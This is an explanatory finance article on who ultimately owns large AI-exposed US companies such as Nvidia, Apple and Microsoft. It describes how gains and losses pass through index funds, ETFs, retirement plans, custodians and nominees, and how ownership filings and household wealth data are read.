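# Who owns large AI-exposed stocks, and who bears the losses when index funds and ETFs hold them

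## What happens to a saver's money when an index fund buys shares?

A few large companies whose value depends heavily on expected earnings from artificial intelligence, such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom, make up more than a third of the S&P 500, the main index of US shares. Most people who own part of these companies do so through a fund or a retirement plan, without choosing the companies individually. If the AI earnings don't arrive, the funds and plans pass the loss on to someone, and working out who requires some knowledge of how they work.

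A share is a slice of a company. Its holder gets a vote at the company's meetings, a part of any dividend the directors choose to pay, and no promise of getting the purchase price back. An index is a published list of shares with a rule for how much each one counts. An index fund holds the shares on the list, in the list's proportions, instead of choosing among them. Dhingra, Sharma and Goel (2026), in *A comprehensive review and analysis of different modeling approaches*, trace the form to 1976, when John Bogle of the Vanguard Group launched a fund that copied the S&P 500. Funds of all kinds, index and otherwise, now hold 33 per cent of US corporate equity, according to the Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book Quick Facts Guide* (2026). (The institute is the US fund industry's trade body.)

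### Why the fund can mostly sit still

Most share indices use capitalisation weighting, which weights each company in proportion to its market value. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology* describes the simplest such index as a portfolio of all the available shares of its companies. "Available" usually means shares that can trade, which excludes blocks that a founder or a government keeps for control.

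Suppose an index contains three companies with 100 million shares each. Company A, the AI-exposed one, trades at $6, B at $3 and C at $1. A saver puts $1,000 into a fund that tracks the index. The fund spends it in the same proportions as the index, which buys 100 shares of each. A's price then halves.

| Company | Market value before | Weight before | Saver's holding before | Market value after | Weight after | Saver's holding after |
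|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600m | 60% | $600 | $300m | 42.9% | $300 |
| B | $300m | 30% | $300 | $300m | 42.9% | $300 |
| C | $100m | 10% | $100 | $100m | 14.3% | $100 |
| Total | $1,000m | 100% | $1,000 | $700m | 100% | $700 |

A's weight has dropped from 60 to 42.9 per cent in both the index and the fund, without the fund placing an order. The two weights match at any prices because the fund owns the same fraction of every company (here one millionth). Its A shares are worth that fraction of A's market value, and its whole portfolio is worth the same fraction of the index's total market value. The fraction cancels when the first is divided by the second, leaving A's weight in the index.

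A fund that tracks an equal-weight index has to trade to restore equal weights when its companies' share prices move by different amounts. If it held $300 in each of three companies and A's share price halved, it would have $150 in A and $300 each in B and C. To get back to equal thirds, it would have to sell $50 of B and $50 of C and buy $100 of A.

A capitalisation-weighted fund trades when savers add or withdraw money, when companies issue or buy back shares, and when the index's list of companies changes. Suppose that after A's fall the index provider replaces C with D, a company worth $200 million. A, B and D are now worth $800 million in total, so D needs a weight of 25 per cent. The fund sells the saver's $100 of C and $37.50 each of A and B to buy $175 of D. The swap does not change the index level, because the provider adjusts the divisor, the number it divides the companies' total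 value by to get that level. A divisor of 10 million puts this index at 100 at the start and at 70 after A's fall. Raising the divisor to about 11.43 million keeps the index at 70 when D joins.

Funds that track very broad indices often buy only a representative sample of the shares, since trading thousands of tiny companies costs more than it is worth. This hardly affects large AI-exposed stocks, because a fund that left out the largest companies would soon stop tracking its index.

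### From the pay cheque to the company's register

A saver could instead put the same $1,000 into an American defined-contribution workplace pension, usually a 401(k) plan, in which the saver bears the investment result. The employer deducts the money from the saver's pay and hands it to the plan. Federal law requires one or more trustees to hold the plan's assets in trust, so the trustees have legal title to the $1,000 and must use it for the plan's members.

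The trustee buys shares in the index fund, which is a separate legal entity, either a corporation or a business trust. The Investment Company Institute's *How US-Registered Investment Companies Operate and the Core Principles Underlying Their Regulation* (2025) explains that a fund typically has no employees. A board of directors oversees the fund and hires firms to do the work. The asset manager (the "investment adviser" in US law) runs the portfolio for a fee, a custodian bank holds the securities, and a transfer agent keeps the list of the fund's own shareholders. That list shows the trustee or a nominee acting for the plan, and the saver's name appears only in the plan's records.

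The fund spends the $1,000 on shares of A, B and C. It cannot simply trust its manager to hold them, because the Investment Company Act of 1940 (U.S. Code, *Transactions of certain affiliated persons and underwriters*) requires a fund to place its securities with a bank or another permitted custodian. The custodian normally keeps them at the Depository Trust Company, the central US depository. Company A's register of shareholders would therefore list Cede & Co., the depository's nominee, rather than the saver, the fund or the manager. Cede & Co. is the registered owner of most shares that American investors hold through intermediaries. An *Investor Bulletin* on holding securities from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, describes the same arrangement for people who buy through a broker, and calls the investor behind the nominee the real or "beneficial" owner.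 *Street Name vs. Registered Holdings* (2023), by Equiniti, a firm that keeps registers for companies, notes that a company therefore does not know who its holders are.

| Where the $1,000 is | Name on the record | Who votes | Who receives income | Who bears the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in the plan's trust | Plan trustee | Nothing to vote on | Saver's plan account | Saver |
| Shares of the index fund | Trustee or its nominee | Trustee or another plan fiduciary, on the fund's directors and on any rise in its management fee | Trustee, for the saver's account | Saver |
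| Shares of A, B and C in the custodian's books | The fund | The fund, in practice usually through its manager | The fund | The fund's holders in proportion, so the saver |
| Shares of A, B and C in the companies' registers | Cede & Co. | Cede & Co. passes the votes down the chain | Cede & Co. passes dividends down the chain | Saver |

The trustee therefore holds legal title to the fund's shares, and Cede & Co. holds legal title to the companies' shares. Neither gains if Nvidia's share price doubles. The custodian doesn't gain either, because custody banks have no beneficial interest in the securities they keep, according to U.S. Bank, which is itself a custodian. Dividends pass from the company to the depository, the custodian, the fund and then the retirement plan, which ordinarily uses them to buy more shares of the fund.

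### What BlackRock and Vanguard do and do not own

Big fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard own almost none of the shares they manage in the economic sense, so they bear little of the loss when prices fall. People often say these firms own a large part of corporate America because US disclosure rules count a firm as a beneficial owner if it can vote or sell a share, regardless of who takes the gain. The managers therefore appear near the top of most companies' lists of largest holders, with percentages that measure control over votes and sales.

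The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research wrote in *Asset Management and Financial Stability* (2013) that managers act mainly as agents, and that gains and losses go to their clients. The office is a more reliable source on this point than the industry because it was looking for dangers in the industry at the time. The industry agrees with it. BlackRock describes itself as investing only on behalf of clients, and the Investment Adviser Association, a lobby group, wrote in comments to US regulators that a fund's assets never become the manager's property.

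Vanguard is different because its funds own the management company. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, investors own the funds and the funds own Vanguard. Savers could therefore be said to own Vanguard indirectly.

The manager receives a fee and has influence over the companies, since the funds usually leave their votes at company meetings to it. Managers can also own part of a fund. Every new US fund has to start with at least $100,000, which the sponsor usually supplies, and managers sometimes invest their own money alongside their clients'. The Office of Financial Research judged such stakes small relative to client money.

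### How a fall in price reaches the saver

A fund's net asset value per share is the value of its holdings less its debts, divided by the number of its shares. Suppose a fund has $100 of shares, no debt, and ten fund shares outstanding, each worth $10. If the holdings fall by 20 per cent, the fund has $80, each fund share is worth $8, and the people who hold the ten shares have lost $20 between them. Under this calculation, nobody else absorbs any of the loss. The custodian, the trustee and Cede & Co. still hold the same number of shares for the same people.

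If $100 in the fund falls to $80, the manager loses only the fee on the missing $20. At an illustrative fee of 0.05 per cent a year, typical of a low-fee index fund, the manager's annual revenue falls from five cents to four. For a manager with $1 trillion in such funds, the same fall costs savers $200 billion and the firm $100 million a year in revenue. The firm's shareholders are also hurt, because it loses a fifth of its income from those funds while its costs stay roughly the same. But in the first year savers lose two thousand times as much as the firm, which collects its fee in bad years as well as good ones.

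An index fund can lose a fifth of its value without failing because it doesn't owe its investors a fixed sum. Each investor is entitled to a proportion of whatever the fund holds, so if a $10 stake falls to $8, the fund owes that investor $8. A bank must repay its depositors in full on demand. If it has $100 of loans and owes depositors $90, a 20 per cent loss on the loans leaves it with $80 and makes it insolvent.

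If a fund borrowed to buy shares, its savers would lose more when prices fell. US law lets a fund borrow from a bank only if its assets stay at least three times the loan. At that limit, a fund with $100 of savers' money could borrow $50 and hold $150 of shares, so savers would lose $30 instead of $20 if the shares fell 20 per cent. Ordinary index funds stay far below the limit, and many funds have a policy of borrowing only in emergencies, up to about 5 per cent of assets.

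### If the manager itself fails

The fund's holdings do not belong to the manager, so the manager's creditors have no claim on them. According to Kiplinger's *Surviving the Broker Blues* (2008), if a firm such as UBS or Morgan Stanley failed, the directors of its funds would hire a new adviser. The saver would still hold the same fund shares, backed by the same company shares at the same custodian.

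If the custodian fails, its general creditors cannot take the assets it holds for clients, as Institutional Investor explains, and the receiver's job is to move those assets to another bank. Nearly all of them are electronic entries, so a quick transfer depends on accurate records. Clients might well have to wait for their assets, but they should not lose them.

British savers have similar but less complete protection. According to a guide Vanguard issued in June 2026, a separate depositary safeguards the assets of its UK and Irish funds, and savers would keep the value of their holdings if the manager became insolvent. But if an investment platform holds customers' fund shares in a pooled nominee account and then fails, the insolvency practitioner may deduct the cost of returning the assets from the assets themselves. The UK's compensation scheme can cover shortfalls of up to £85,000 per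 person per firm, but it does not extend to funds based in Ireland, where Vanguard's ETFs for British savers are based.

These protections guard against theft, mix-ups and claims by other people's creditors, not against a fall in the price of Nvidia. They also don't cover exchange-traded notes, which look much like funds. An exchange-traded note, such as those Bear Stearns sold, promises to pay the return on an index but holds no shares. Its buyer has made an unsecured loan to the issuer and would have to claim alongside its other creditors if the issuer failed.

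### Getting the money out

A saver in an ordinary mutual fund sells fund shares back to the fund. If a US fund sets its price at 4 p.m., every order received before then gets that afternoon's net asset value, so the saver does not know the price when placing the order. The fund must pay within seven days. It can use cash on hand or money from other savers' purchases that day, and if those fall short, it has to sell shares of A, B and C.

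Ordinary savers trade shares of an exchange-traded fund (ETF) with one another on the stock exchange, and these trades don't change the fund's holdings. Only authorised participants, large financial firms that have signed a contract for the purpose, may deal with the fund itself, typically in blocks of 50,000 shares. The Investment Company Institute's *ETF Basics and Structure* explains that a participant creates ETF shares by delivering a basket of securities that the fund specified the day before, usually a slice of its portfolio, in return for a block of new ETF shares of equal value. To redeem shares, the participant returns a block and receives a basket of securities.

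This swap also keeps the ETF's price close to the value of its holdings. Say the shares behind each ETF share are worth $10, but selling has pushed the ETF down to $9.90. A participant buys 50,000 ETF shares for $495,000 and at the same time sells the underlying shares short (that is, sells borrowed shares) for $500,000. At the end of the day it gives the ETF shares to the fund, receives the underlying shares in exchange, and returns them to the lender. It keeps $5,000 less costs. The buying raises the ETF's price and the short sales lower the prices of the underlying shares, until the gap is too small for the trade to be profitable. When the ETF trades above the value of its holdings, participants do the reverse.

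Participants' contracts allow them to do this but don't require it, and they do it only for profit. The institute counted 54 firms with such agreements in 2024, of which 37 used them. Three banks (Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan) handled more than half of the volume. Regulators have worried that these firms would step back in a panic. By the institute's figures, more of them took part during the COVID-19 crisis than in a normal period, and at much higher volume, which is reassuring, though it is only one episode. If the link did weaken, a saver could have to sell below net asset value, a risk that a mutual fund investor does not run.

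There is also a tax difference. A mutual fund that sells shares at a profit to pay departing savers passes the taxable gain to everyone who stayed. An ETF can avoid the sale, and so the gain, by handing over the shares instead, according to another SEC *Investor Bulletin*. The authorised participant who receives the shares may still sell them, and economists disagree about how much selling by mutual funds or authorised participants deepens a market fall.

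## Who owns the large AI-exposed companies?

Vanguard, BlackRock, State Street, Geode and Fidelity together manage more than a quarter of the shares of Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple. The gains and losses on those shares go to the firms' clients. Company and manager filings give the stakes of managers and founders to within about a percentage point. The clients are not named in any public record, and the only data on them are national statistics, which cover US shares as a whole rather than individual companies.

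### The managers' stakes

Before its annual meeting, a US listed company sends shareholders a proxy statement that lists the holdings of the directors, the top executives and anyone known to have more than 5 per cent. The company takes the 5 per cent figures from Schedule 13G, a form that large holders with no plan to seek control file with the SEC. Smaller stakes appear in Form 13F, a list of US-listed holdings that any manager with at least $100 million of them must file within 45 days of the end of each quarter. State Street, Geode and Fidelity usually manage less than 5 per cent of a big technology company, so their stakes have to come from 13Fs.

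The table shows the percentage of each company's shares that each manager holds. The Apple figures come from Equibles (2026), a website that compiles 13Fs, and the Nvidia figures come from Equibles and from SentiSense's *Nvidia Corp (NVDA) Ownership & Trading Activity* (2026). Both sets are for 30 June 2026. The Microsoft figures come from Investing.com's page *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)* and date from the spring.

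| Manager | Nvidia | Apple | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| BlackRock | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| State Street | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Geode | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fidelity | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Together | 29 | 26 | 27 |

Four of the rows vary little between companies because a manager that mostly runs index funds owns nearly the same percentage of every company in the index. Fidelity's fund managers mostly choose which stocks to hold, and in June they held about twice as large a percentage of Nvidia as of Apple.

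Trading over the summer shows the same difference. According to HoldingsIntel (2026), which tracks the filings for 30 September, BlackRock's Nvidia holding fell by 0.1 per cent during the quarter and State Street's rose by 1.5 per cent. The holding that matches Fidelity's June total fell by 9.1 per cent, to 933 million shares, or about 3.9 per cent of Nvidia.

Index managers hold somewhat smaller stakes in companies whose founders still own large blocks. Vanguard's *Illustrative beneficial ownership information* (2026) lists share counts for the end of 2025 equal to 7.9 per cent of Amazon and, across its two listed share classes, 7.9 per cent of Alphabet. Equibles' *VANGUARD GROUP INC* (2026) lists 200 million Meta shares on the same date, or about 8 per cent of the company. Most indices leave founders' blocks, such as Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta, out of a company's weight, which partly explains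 why the funds that track them own a smaller fraction of the whole company.

BlackRock owns 6.9 per cent of Amazon, according to the share-data site Simply Wall St (2026). State Street and Geode should own about 4 and 2.5 per cent respectively, or slightly less, of each of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, since they manage the same kind of funds as BlackRock.

### How to read the filings

Each figure in the table combines the holdings of many funds. BlackRock's 8 per cent of Apple is spread over 24 legal entities. The one that runs its American ETFs holds 37 per cent of the stake, the trust company that pools money for pension plans and other institutions holds 26 per cent, and the Irish company that runs ETFs for European savers holds 11 per cent. Vanguard's S&P 500 fund alone held 636 million Nvidia shares on 31 July 2026 (Vanguard, 2026), more than a quarter of all the Nvidia shares Vanguard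 manages.

The filings also don't separate index money from actively managed money. For example, Geode runs Fidelity's index funds under contract, so the shares those funds hold appear under Geode's name, while shares held by Fidelity's stock-picking funds appear under Fidelity's. Anyone who adds up "index managers" by name will count BlackRock's active funds as index money and may leave out Geode.

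Vanguard's holdings have been easy to misstate since 12 January 2026, when it divided the management of its US funds between two subsidiaries, Vanguard Capital Management and Vanguard Portfolio Management, which now report separately. The parent had reported 9.3 per cent of Nvidia for the end of 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy's *VANGUARD GROUP INC* (2026). A few months later, the proxy statement from NVIDIA (2026) listed Vanguard Capital Management at 7.31 per cent and omitted the other subsidiary, which was below the 5 per cent line. The lower figure reflects the change in reporting, not a sale of a fifth of Vanguard's Nvidia shares. Alphabet (2026) has no Vanguard line in its own table and says in a footnote that it does not know whether any Vanguard unit still exceeds 5 per cent. The 9.4 per cent for Apple in the table is the sum of the holdings of three separate Vanguard filers (6.57,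 2.29 and 0.57 per cent).

Even a single filer can report two different stakes in a company for the same day. For 31 March 2026, VCP Scanner (2026) shows Vanguard Capital Management with 6.35 per cent of Nvidia on its 13F, compared with the 7.31 per cent on its 13G. The difference, about 240 million shares, is probably held in portfolios that sister companies manage, because Vanguard Capital Management also handles voting for Vanguard's British and Australian arms and for part of its trust company.

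Ownership figures in proxy statements can also be out of date. The 2026 proxy statements of Nvidia, Alphabet and Apple all report BlackRock's stake as of December 2023, because a 13G filer has to update the form only after a material change. Apple's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) therefore puts BlackRock at 7.10 per cent, while BlackRock's June 13F gives 7.97 per cent.

Finally, "institutional ownership" includes more than shares held by funds. SentiSense counts 5,883 institutions holding 16.6 billion Nvidia shares, or 69 per cent of the company. But a 13F covers any account over which the manager has discretion, including those of rich individuals. Morgan Stanley reported 243 million Apple shares in June. About three-quarters of them were in its brokerage for private clients and in Parametric, a subsidiary that builds tailored portfolios, largely for wealthy people who want to save tax. Trading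 firms also file 13Fs, and some websites list their options next to other firms' shares. Equibles' Apple table, for example, includes Susquehanna's call options (rights to buy at a set price) on 43 million shares. 13Fs also omit short positions, so a firm that has bet against a company by selling borrowed shares can look like an ordinary owner.

### Founders and insiders

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, holds 870.6 million shares, or 3.58 per cent of the company, according to its proxy statement. That includes 58.7 million shares held by a family foundation. Huang and his wife have no financial interest in those shares, but SEC rules count them because the couple votes them. Without the foundation, the family's stake is 3.3 per cent, worth about $185 billion at the 30 September share price. Nvidia's 14 directors and executive officers, including Huang, together hold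 3.94 per cent.

Jeff Bezos has the largest individual stake in Amazon. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* (2026), citing the proxy statement, puts it at 950 million shares, or 8.8 per cent, while Simply Wall St gives 879 million, or 8.15 per cent. Most of the difference is probably shares that Bezos's former wife, MacKenzie Scott, received in their 2019 divorce and whose votes she left with him. If Amazon's share price halves, Scott or whoever now owns those shares bears the loss on them.

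Alphabet's founders hold a much larger share of the votes than of the stock, because their Class B shares carry ten votes each. Sergey Brin has 25.3 per cent of the votes but owns about 5.9 per cent of the company, counting all three share classes. The 5.9 per cent includes Class C shares, which have no votes but the same claim on profits, and which the proxy table leaves out. FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc* (2026) reproduces a February filing in which Brin reported about 360 million Class C shares, and Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) gives a total of 5.4 billion for the class. Larry Page has 27.4 per cent of the votes, and his Class B shares amount to 3.2 per cent of the company, before counting any Class C. At Meta, Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of the shares and has a majority of the votes.

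Apple is at the other extreme: its 12 directors and executives own 0.06 per cent between them.

These lists can miss large individual shareholders, as Microsoft shows. Steve Ballmer, its former chief executive, reported about 333 million shares on leaving the board in 2014. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) gives 7.43 billion shares outstanding, so if he still holds them all, he owns about 4.5 per cent of the company, more than the share State Street manages. But a private person with less than 5 per cent and no board seat does not have to file anything. The same applies to Bill Gates, who left the board in 2020. The Gates Foundation has sold the last of its Microsoft shares, as MarketBeat (2026) reported in May.

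### How much of the market belongs to index investors

Vanguard, BlackRock, State Street and Geode together manage about 24 per cent of Nvidia. That figure includes some actively managed money and omits many smaller index managers, so it isn't the share held by index investors. Economists' estimates of that share for the whole market depend heavily on who counts as an index investor.

The usual way to measure passive ownership is to add up the holdings of registered index funds, both mutual funds and ETFs. Alex Chinco and Marco Sammon put that total at 16 per cent of the US stock market in 2021, but argued in *The Passive-Ownership Share Is Double What You Think It Is* (2024) that the true passive share was 33.5 per cent.

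Chinco and Sammon estimated how much index trackers own from trading on the days when an index changes its list of companies. Investors who track an index closely want to buy a newcomer at that day's closing price, because the index provider uses the same price. Suppose a company with 100 million shares joins an index, and 21 million of its shares change hands at the close that day, compared with one million on an ordinary day. Trackers must have bought about 20 million shares, or 20 per cent of the company, so they probably own about 20 per cent of every other company in the index too. Chinco and Sammon did this calculation for the main US indices and combined the results.

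Their total is higher because it includes investors who copy an index without being an index fund. Some large pension funds and sovereign funds run index portfolios in-house. Asset managers run others in separate accounts and in pooled trusts that are not registered funds. BlackRock's trust company, which holds a quarter of BlackRock's Apple shares, mostly manages portfolios of this second kind. The total also includes "closet indexers", managers who charge for picking shares but hold portfolios very close to the index.

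The volume-based estimate could be too high if dealers trade the same shares among themselves at the close before a tracker buys them, or too low if trackers spread their purchases over several days to get a better price. The broader figure still looks closer to the truth than the fund count. Four managers alone hold 24 per cent of Nvidia, and even after a generous deduction for their active funds, 16 per cent seems too low for all index investors. The fund count has also grown since 2021.

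A pension fund that runs its own index portfolio loses as much on Nvidia as one that pays BlackRock to run the same portfolio. The broader estimate matters mainly because it implies that about a third of the market, rather than a sixth, is held by people and institutions that own AI-exposed stocks simply because those stocks are in the index.

### From managers to final owners

Estimates of look-through ownership start from the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*, a quarterly release also known as the Z.1. It divides US corporate shares among sectors such as mutual funds, pension funds, insurers, foreigners and households. The release is awkward for this purpose because it lists funds as owners, although they only pass gains and losses on to their investors. Its household figure is also too broad, because the Fed calculates it by subtracting the other sectors' reported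 holdings from the total, which leaves in shares held by charities, university endowments and American hedge funds.

Steven Rosenthal of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, and several co-authors have reworked these accounts to find out who still pays tax on dividends and capital gains. They assign each fund's shares to the fund's holders, then subtract individual retirement accounts (IRAs, personal pensions with tax relief) and non-profits from the household remainder. The result is an estimate of the shares held in ordinary taxable accounts.

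Rosenthal and Lydia Austin, in *The Dwindling Taxable Share of U.S. Corporate Stock* (2016), found that taxable accounts held more than 80 per cent of US corporate stock in 1965 and about 24 per cent in 2015. Rosenthal and Theo Burke updated the work in *Who's Left to Tax?* (2020), with these approximate results for 2019:

| Final owner | Share of US corporate stock |
|---|---|
| Foreign investors | 40% |
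| US retirement plans and IRAs | 30% |
| US taxable accounts | 25% |
| Non-profits and others | 5% |

The retirement row combines two groups of savers. People with a 401(k) or an IRA bear the gains and losses on their investments, while the employer or the state owes members of defined-benefit plans a fixed pension regardless of how Nvidia's stock performs. Defined-benefit plans make up the smaller part of the row, and the table omits the taxpayers and shareholders who back them.

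The table's foreign row is too high for a company like Nvidia because it includes direct investment, in which a foreign parent owns an American subsidiary outright, as a Japanese carmaker owns its US factories. Nvidia has no such parent. Counting only portfolio investors, foreigners held a little under a fifth of US shares in 2025, according to the Fed's accounts. That share is probably a better guide to the large AI-exposed companies, and using it would raise every American row in the table.

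The 13F filings identify some of these foreign owners. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's state oil fund, held 1.3 per cent of Apple in June 2026. The Swiss National Bank held 0.3 per cent, and Legal & General, a British insurer and pension manager, held 0.7 per cent. Most of the 0.9 per cent that BlackRock manages from Ireland is also held for European savers, although the filings list it under an American manager's name.

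Some of the owners are companies. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, owns 1.6 per cent of Apple, and Berkshire's shareholders ultimately own that stake. Because Berkshire is in the S&P 500, many of those shareholders are savers in the same index funds that own Apple directly.

### Which households

The Fed's *Distributional Financial Accounts* break down the holdings of the American households in the table by wealth. Fed economists take the household totals from the Z.1 and divide them up using the *Survey of Consumer Finances*, which asks several thousand families every three years what they own and owe. The survey leaves out the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list, so the economists add their wealth separately. They interpolate between surveys.

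| Households, ranked by wealth | Approximate share of household-owned shares and fund assets |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% |
| Next 9% | 38% |
| Next 40% | 11% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The richest tenth of households own about 88 per cent of shares. If 100 households owned $100 of shares in these proportions, the ten richest would have $8.80 each on average and the other ninety about 13 cents each.

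These figures include IRAs but leave out workplace plans such as 401(k)s, which the Fed counts separately on the household balance sheet as pension entitlements. Since 401(k)s are the main way people outside the richest tenth own shares, the table makes ownership look somewhat more concentrated than it is. Edward Wolff, an economist at New York University, counted shares held directly and indirectly, including through 401(k)s, and found that the richest tenth of households owned 84 per cent of them in 2016.

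In Gallup polling, 62 per cent of American adults say they have money in the stock market, whether in single shares, a fund or a retirement account. The Fed's 2022 survey found a similar figure, 58 per cent of families. This is compatible with the 88 per cent figure, because most Americans own some shares but most of those own few. People sometimes cite the 62 per cent to show that a fall in AI shares would hit ordinary Americans, and the 88 per cent to show that it would hit only the rich. A very large number of people would see a loss on their statements, but wealthier holders would bear most of the loss in dollars.

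### The gap between one company and its households

No public source traces the shares of one company to households by wealth. Ownership records mostly name intermediaries. Nvidia's register lists Cede & Co., 13F filings list the manager, and a fund's own list of holders often shows a broker or a pension plan. The Fed's survey records how much families hold in shares, but not in which companies. A fund investor's tax form shows dividends from the fund, not from Nvidia.

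Any claim such as "the richest tenth own 88 per cent of Nvidia" assumes that every group of owners holds the same mix of shares. This is nearly true for index savers. A 401(k) member with $2,000 in an S&P 500 fund and a millionaire with $2 million in the same fund have the same percentage of that money in Nvidia. If Chinco and Sammon are right, index investing accounts for about a third of the market.

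The assumption is weaker for the other two-thirds. The best-documented error is that it understates the share owned by the very richest households, because founders' blocks belong entirely to them. Zuckerberg owns 13 per cent of Meta, which is more than the poorer nine-tenths of American households would own if the averages applied. Those households own 12 per cent of the stock that households hold, but foreigners, pension plans and non-profits own much of the rest, so their share of Meta would be below 12 per cent. The averages should be much more accurate for Apple, where insiders own almost nothing. Shares paid to early employees and long-serving executives add to the same error, though most of these holdings are not visible.

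Small investors can also own these companies directly by buying individual shares. Investing.com attributes 31 per cent of Nvidia to "public companies and retail investors" on its page *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*, and 35 per cent of Apple on its page *Apple Inc (AAPL)*. Those figures do not measure small investors' holdings alone, because they cover everything left after the funds and institutions, including Huang's stake in Nvidia and the shares of corporate holders and anyone else who does not file. Only about a fifth of American families owned any individual shares in 2022, and those families were richer than average.

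With workplace plans left out, as in the Fed's figures, 88 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high for the founder-led companies. It is a reasonable guess for Apple and Microsoft. Nobody has the data to make a better estimate.

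## How much of an index saver's money depends on AI?

An American with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund has about $39,000 of it in ten companies, including $29,000 in five of them. *Nvidia whiplash shows how much investors' financial futures depend on tech* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported those figures on 25 November from the broker Charles Schwab. Estimates of the share that depends on AI usually run from a little over a quarter of the fund to nearly half, depending on which companies count as AI companies. Most workplace savers also hold foreign shares and bonds, which roughly halves the AI-dependent share for a young saver and lowers it further with age.

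### Concentration in different funds

Published figures for the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 differ. Greenberg (2026), in *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*, put it at a record 43 per cent in mid-July. Vanguard's S&P 500 fund had 39.1 per cent of its assets in the ten largest companies on 31 July, according to Vanguard's published weights. Share price changes over two weeks are unlikely to explain a gap of four points. Differences in method explain part of such gaps. Alphabet has two listed share classes, and counting them as separate holdings lowers the 31 July figure to 37.6 per cent. Some analysts also use each company's whole market value, while the index counts only the shares available to trade.

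The combined weight of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 has barely changed in over a year, but the weight of the five largest has grown. Charles Schwab's *Every Brea(d)th You Take* put the top ten at 40 per cent and the top five at 27 per cent in August 2025, and S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500* (2025), the index provider's own factsheet, put the top ten at 39.7 per cent that November.

Other funds hold the same companies in different amounts. The table gives rough figures for the common types.

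| Fund | Share in the ten largest companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 39% | Vanguard's fund, July 2026 |
| Whole US market | about 34% | S&P 500 companies are some 87% of US market value |
| World, developed countries | about 27% | About 70% in US shares; US companies only |
| World, with emerging markets | about 23% | About 60% in US shares; US companies only |
| Nasdaq-100 | about half | Typical of recent years |

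The Nasdaq-100 tracks the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, so technology makes up more of it than of the S&P 500. Growth funds, which hold companies with fast-rising sales or profits, can be even more concentrated. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SCHG's Top Ten Holdings Now Drive 59 Percent of the Fund* (2026), a large Schwab growth ETF held 197 stocks in May but had 59 per cent of its money in ten of them.

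Technology-sector funds are the most concentrated of the familiar types, though they leave out some companies that savers would expect to find. The standard industry classification puts Alphabet and Meta in communications and Amazon in consumer goods and services. Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft dominate the technology sector. In July they made up 20 per cent of the S&P 500, and the whole sector made up a little over a third, so a technology fund that applied the index weights without a cap would have had more than half its money in those three companies. Many such funds do apply a cap. Because Amazon is classed as a consumer company, it can also be a large part of consumer funds. Jones, in *The most-owned Magnificent Seven stocks by US funds*, found an ETF of American consumer companies, sold to British savers, with 34.2 per cent of its money in Amazon.

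Holding several funds may therefore add little diversification. *Nvidia Is the Biggest Bet in Your Index Fund* (Mauck, 2026) described a fall in Nvidia's stock that reached 401(k) savers through three funds at once. Someone who splits $10,000 equally between an S&P 500 fund and the Schwab growth ETF has about $4,900 in the two funds' ten largest holdings, and most of those companies are on both lists.

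### Which companies count as AI companies

There is no official list of AI-exposed stocks. Four ways of counting give four answers for the same index.

| What counts as AI-exposed | Share of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom | 27.7% (July 2026) |
| The "Magnificent Seven": the first five of those, plus Apple and Tesla | 33.2% (July 2026) |
| The ten largest companies | 39.1% (July 2026) |
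| A list of 41 AI-related companies | 48.7% (October 2026) |

The ten largest companies are the easiest group to look up but the worst match for AI. In July they included JPMorgan Chase and Berkshire Hathaway, which together made up 2.9 per cent of the index and depend little on chips or data centres. Market commentators coined the label "Magnificent Seven" before the present spending boom. It leaves out Broadcom and the memory maker Micron, which both sell directly to data centres, and includes Apple, which earns most of its money from phones and services. Apple alone is 7 per cent of the index, so whether to count it as an AI stock changes the answer more than any other choice.

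The widest count is in Bianco (2026), *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, which uses a classification by Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan. It includes 29 companies with direct AI business, eight electricity and gas utilities, and four makers of capital equipment. The utilities and equipment makers are included because data centres need power and machinery, so a halt in building them would hurt these suppliers too. But a utility also sells power to homes, and its regulated income would not disappear with the data centres.

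Each of these counts treats a company as either wholly exposed or not exposed. A better measure would multiply each company's weight by the fraction of its value that rests on AI earnings. A company that is 6 per cent of the index and owes a third of its value to AI would then add 2 percentage points, where the lists above add 6 or nothing. Nobody can observe that fraction, because a single share price covers all of a company's businesses. For Nvidia, the fraction must be most of the price. For Amazon, which also has shops, warehouses and an older cloud business, it could be a fifth or a half, depending on the forecaster.

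A middle figure of about a third seems the most defensible. The six companies in the first row and twelve smaller makers of chips, storage and networking equipment from Vanguard's list together make up 34.4 per cent. This total excludes Apple, Tesla, the banks and the utilities. The Magnificent Seven figure is close to it only by coincidence, because that group includes Apple and Tesla but omits chipmakers with about the same combined weight.

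### The effective number of holdings

An S&P 500 fund holds about 500 companies, but it is much less spread out than a fund with an equal amount in each. The effective number of holdings puts a figure on the difference. It equals one divided by the sum of the squared weights, with the weights written as fractions:

N = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If 500 companies each have a weight of 0.002, each square is 0.000004, the squares add up to 0.002, and N is 500. If three companies have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, and N is about 2.2.

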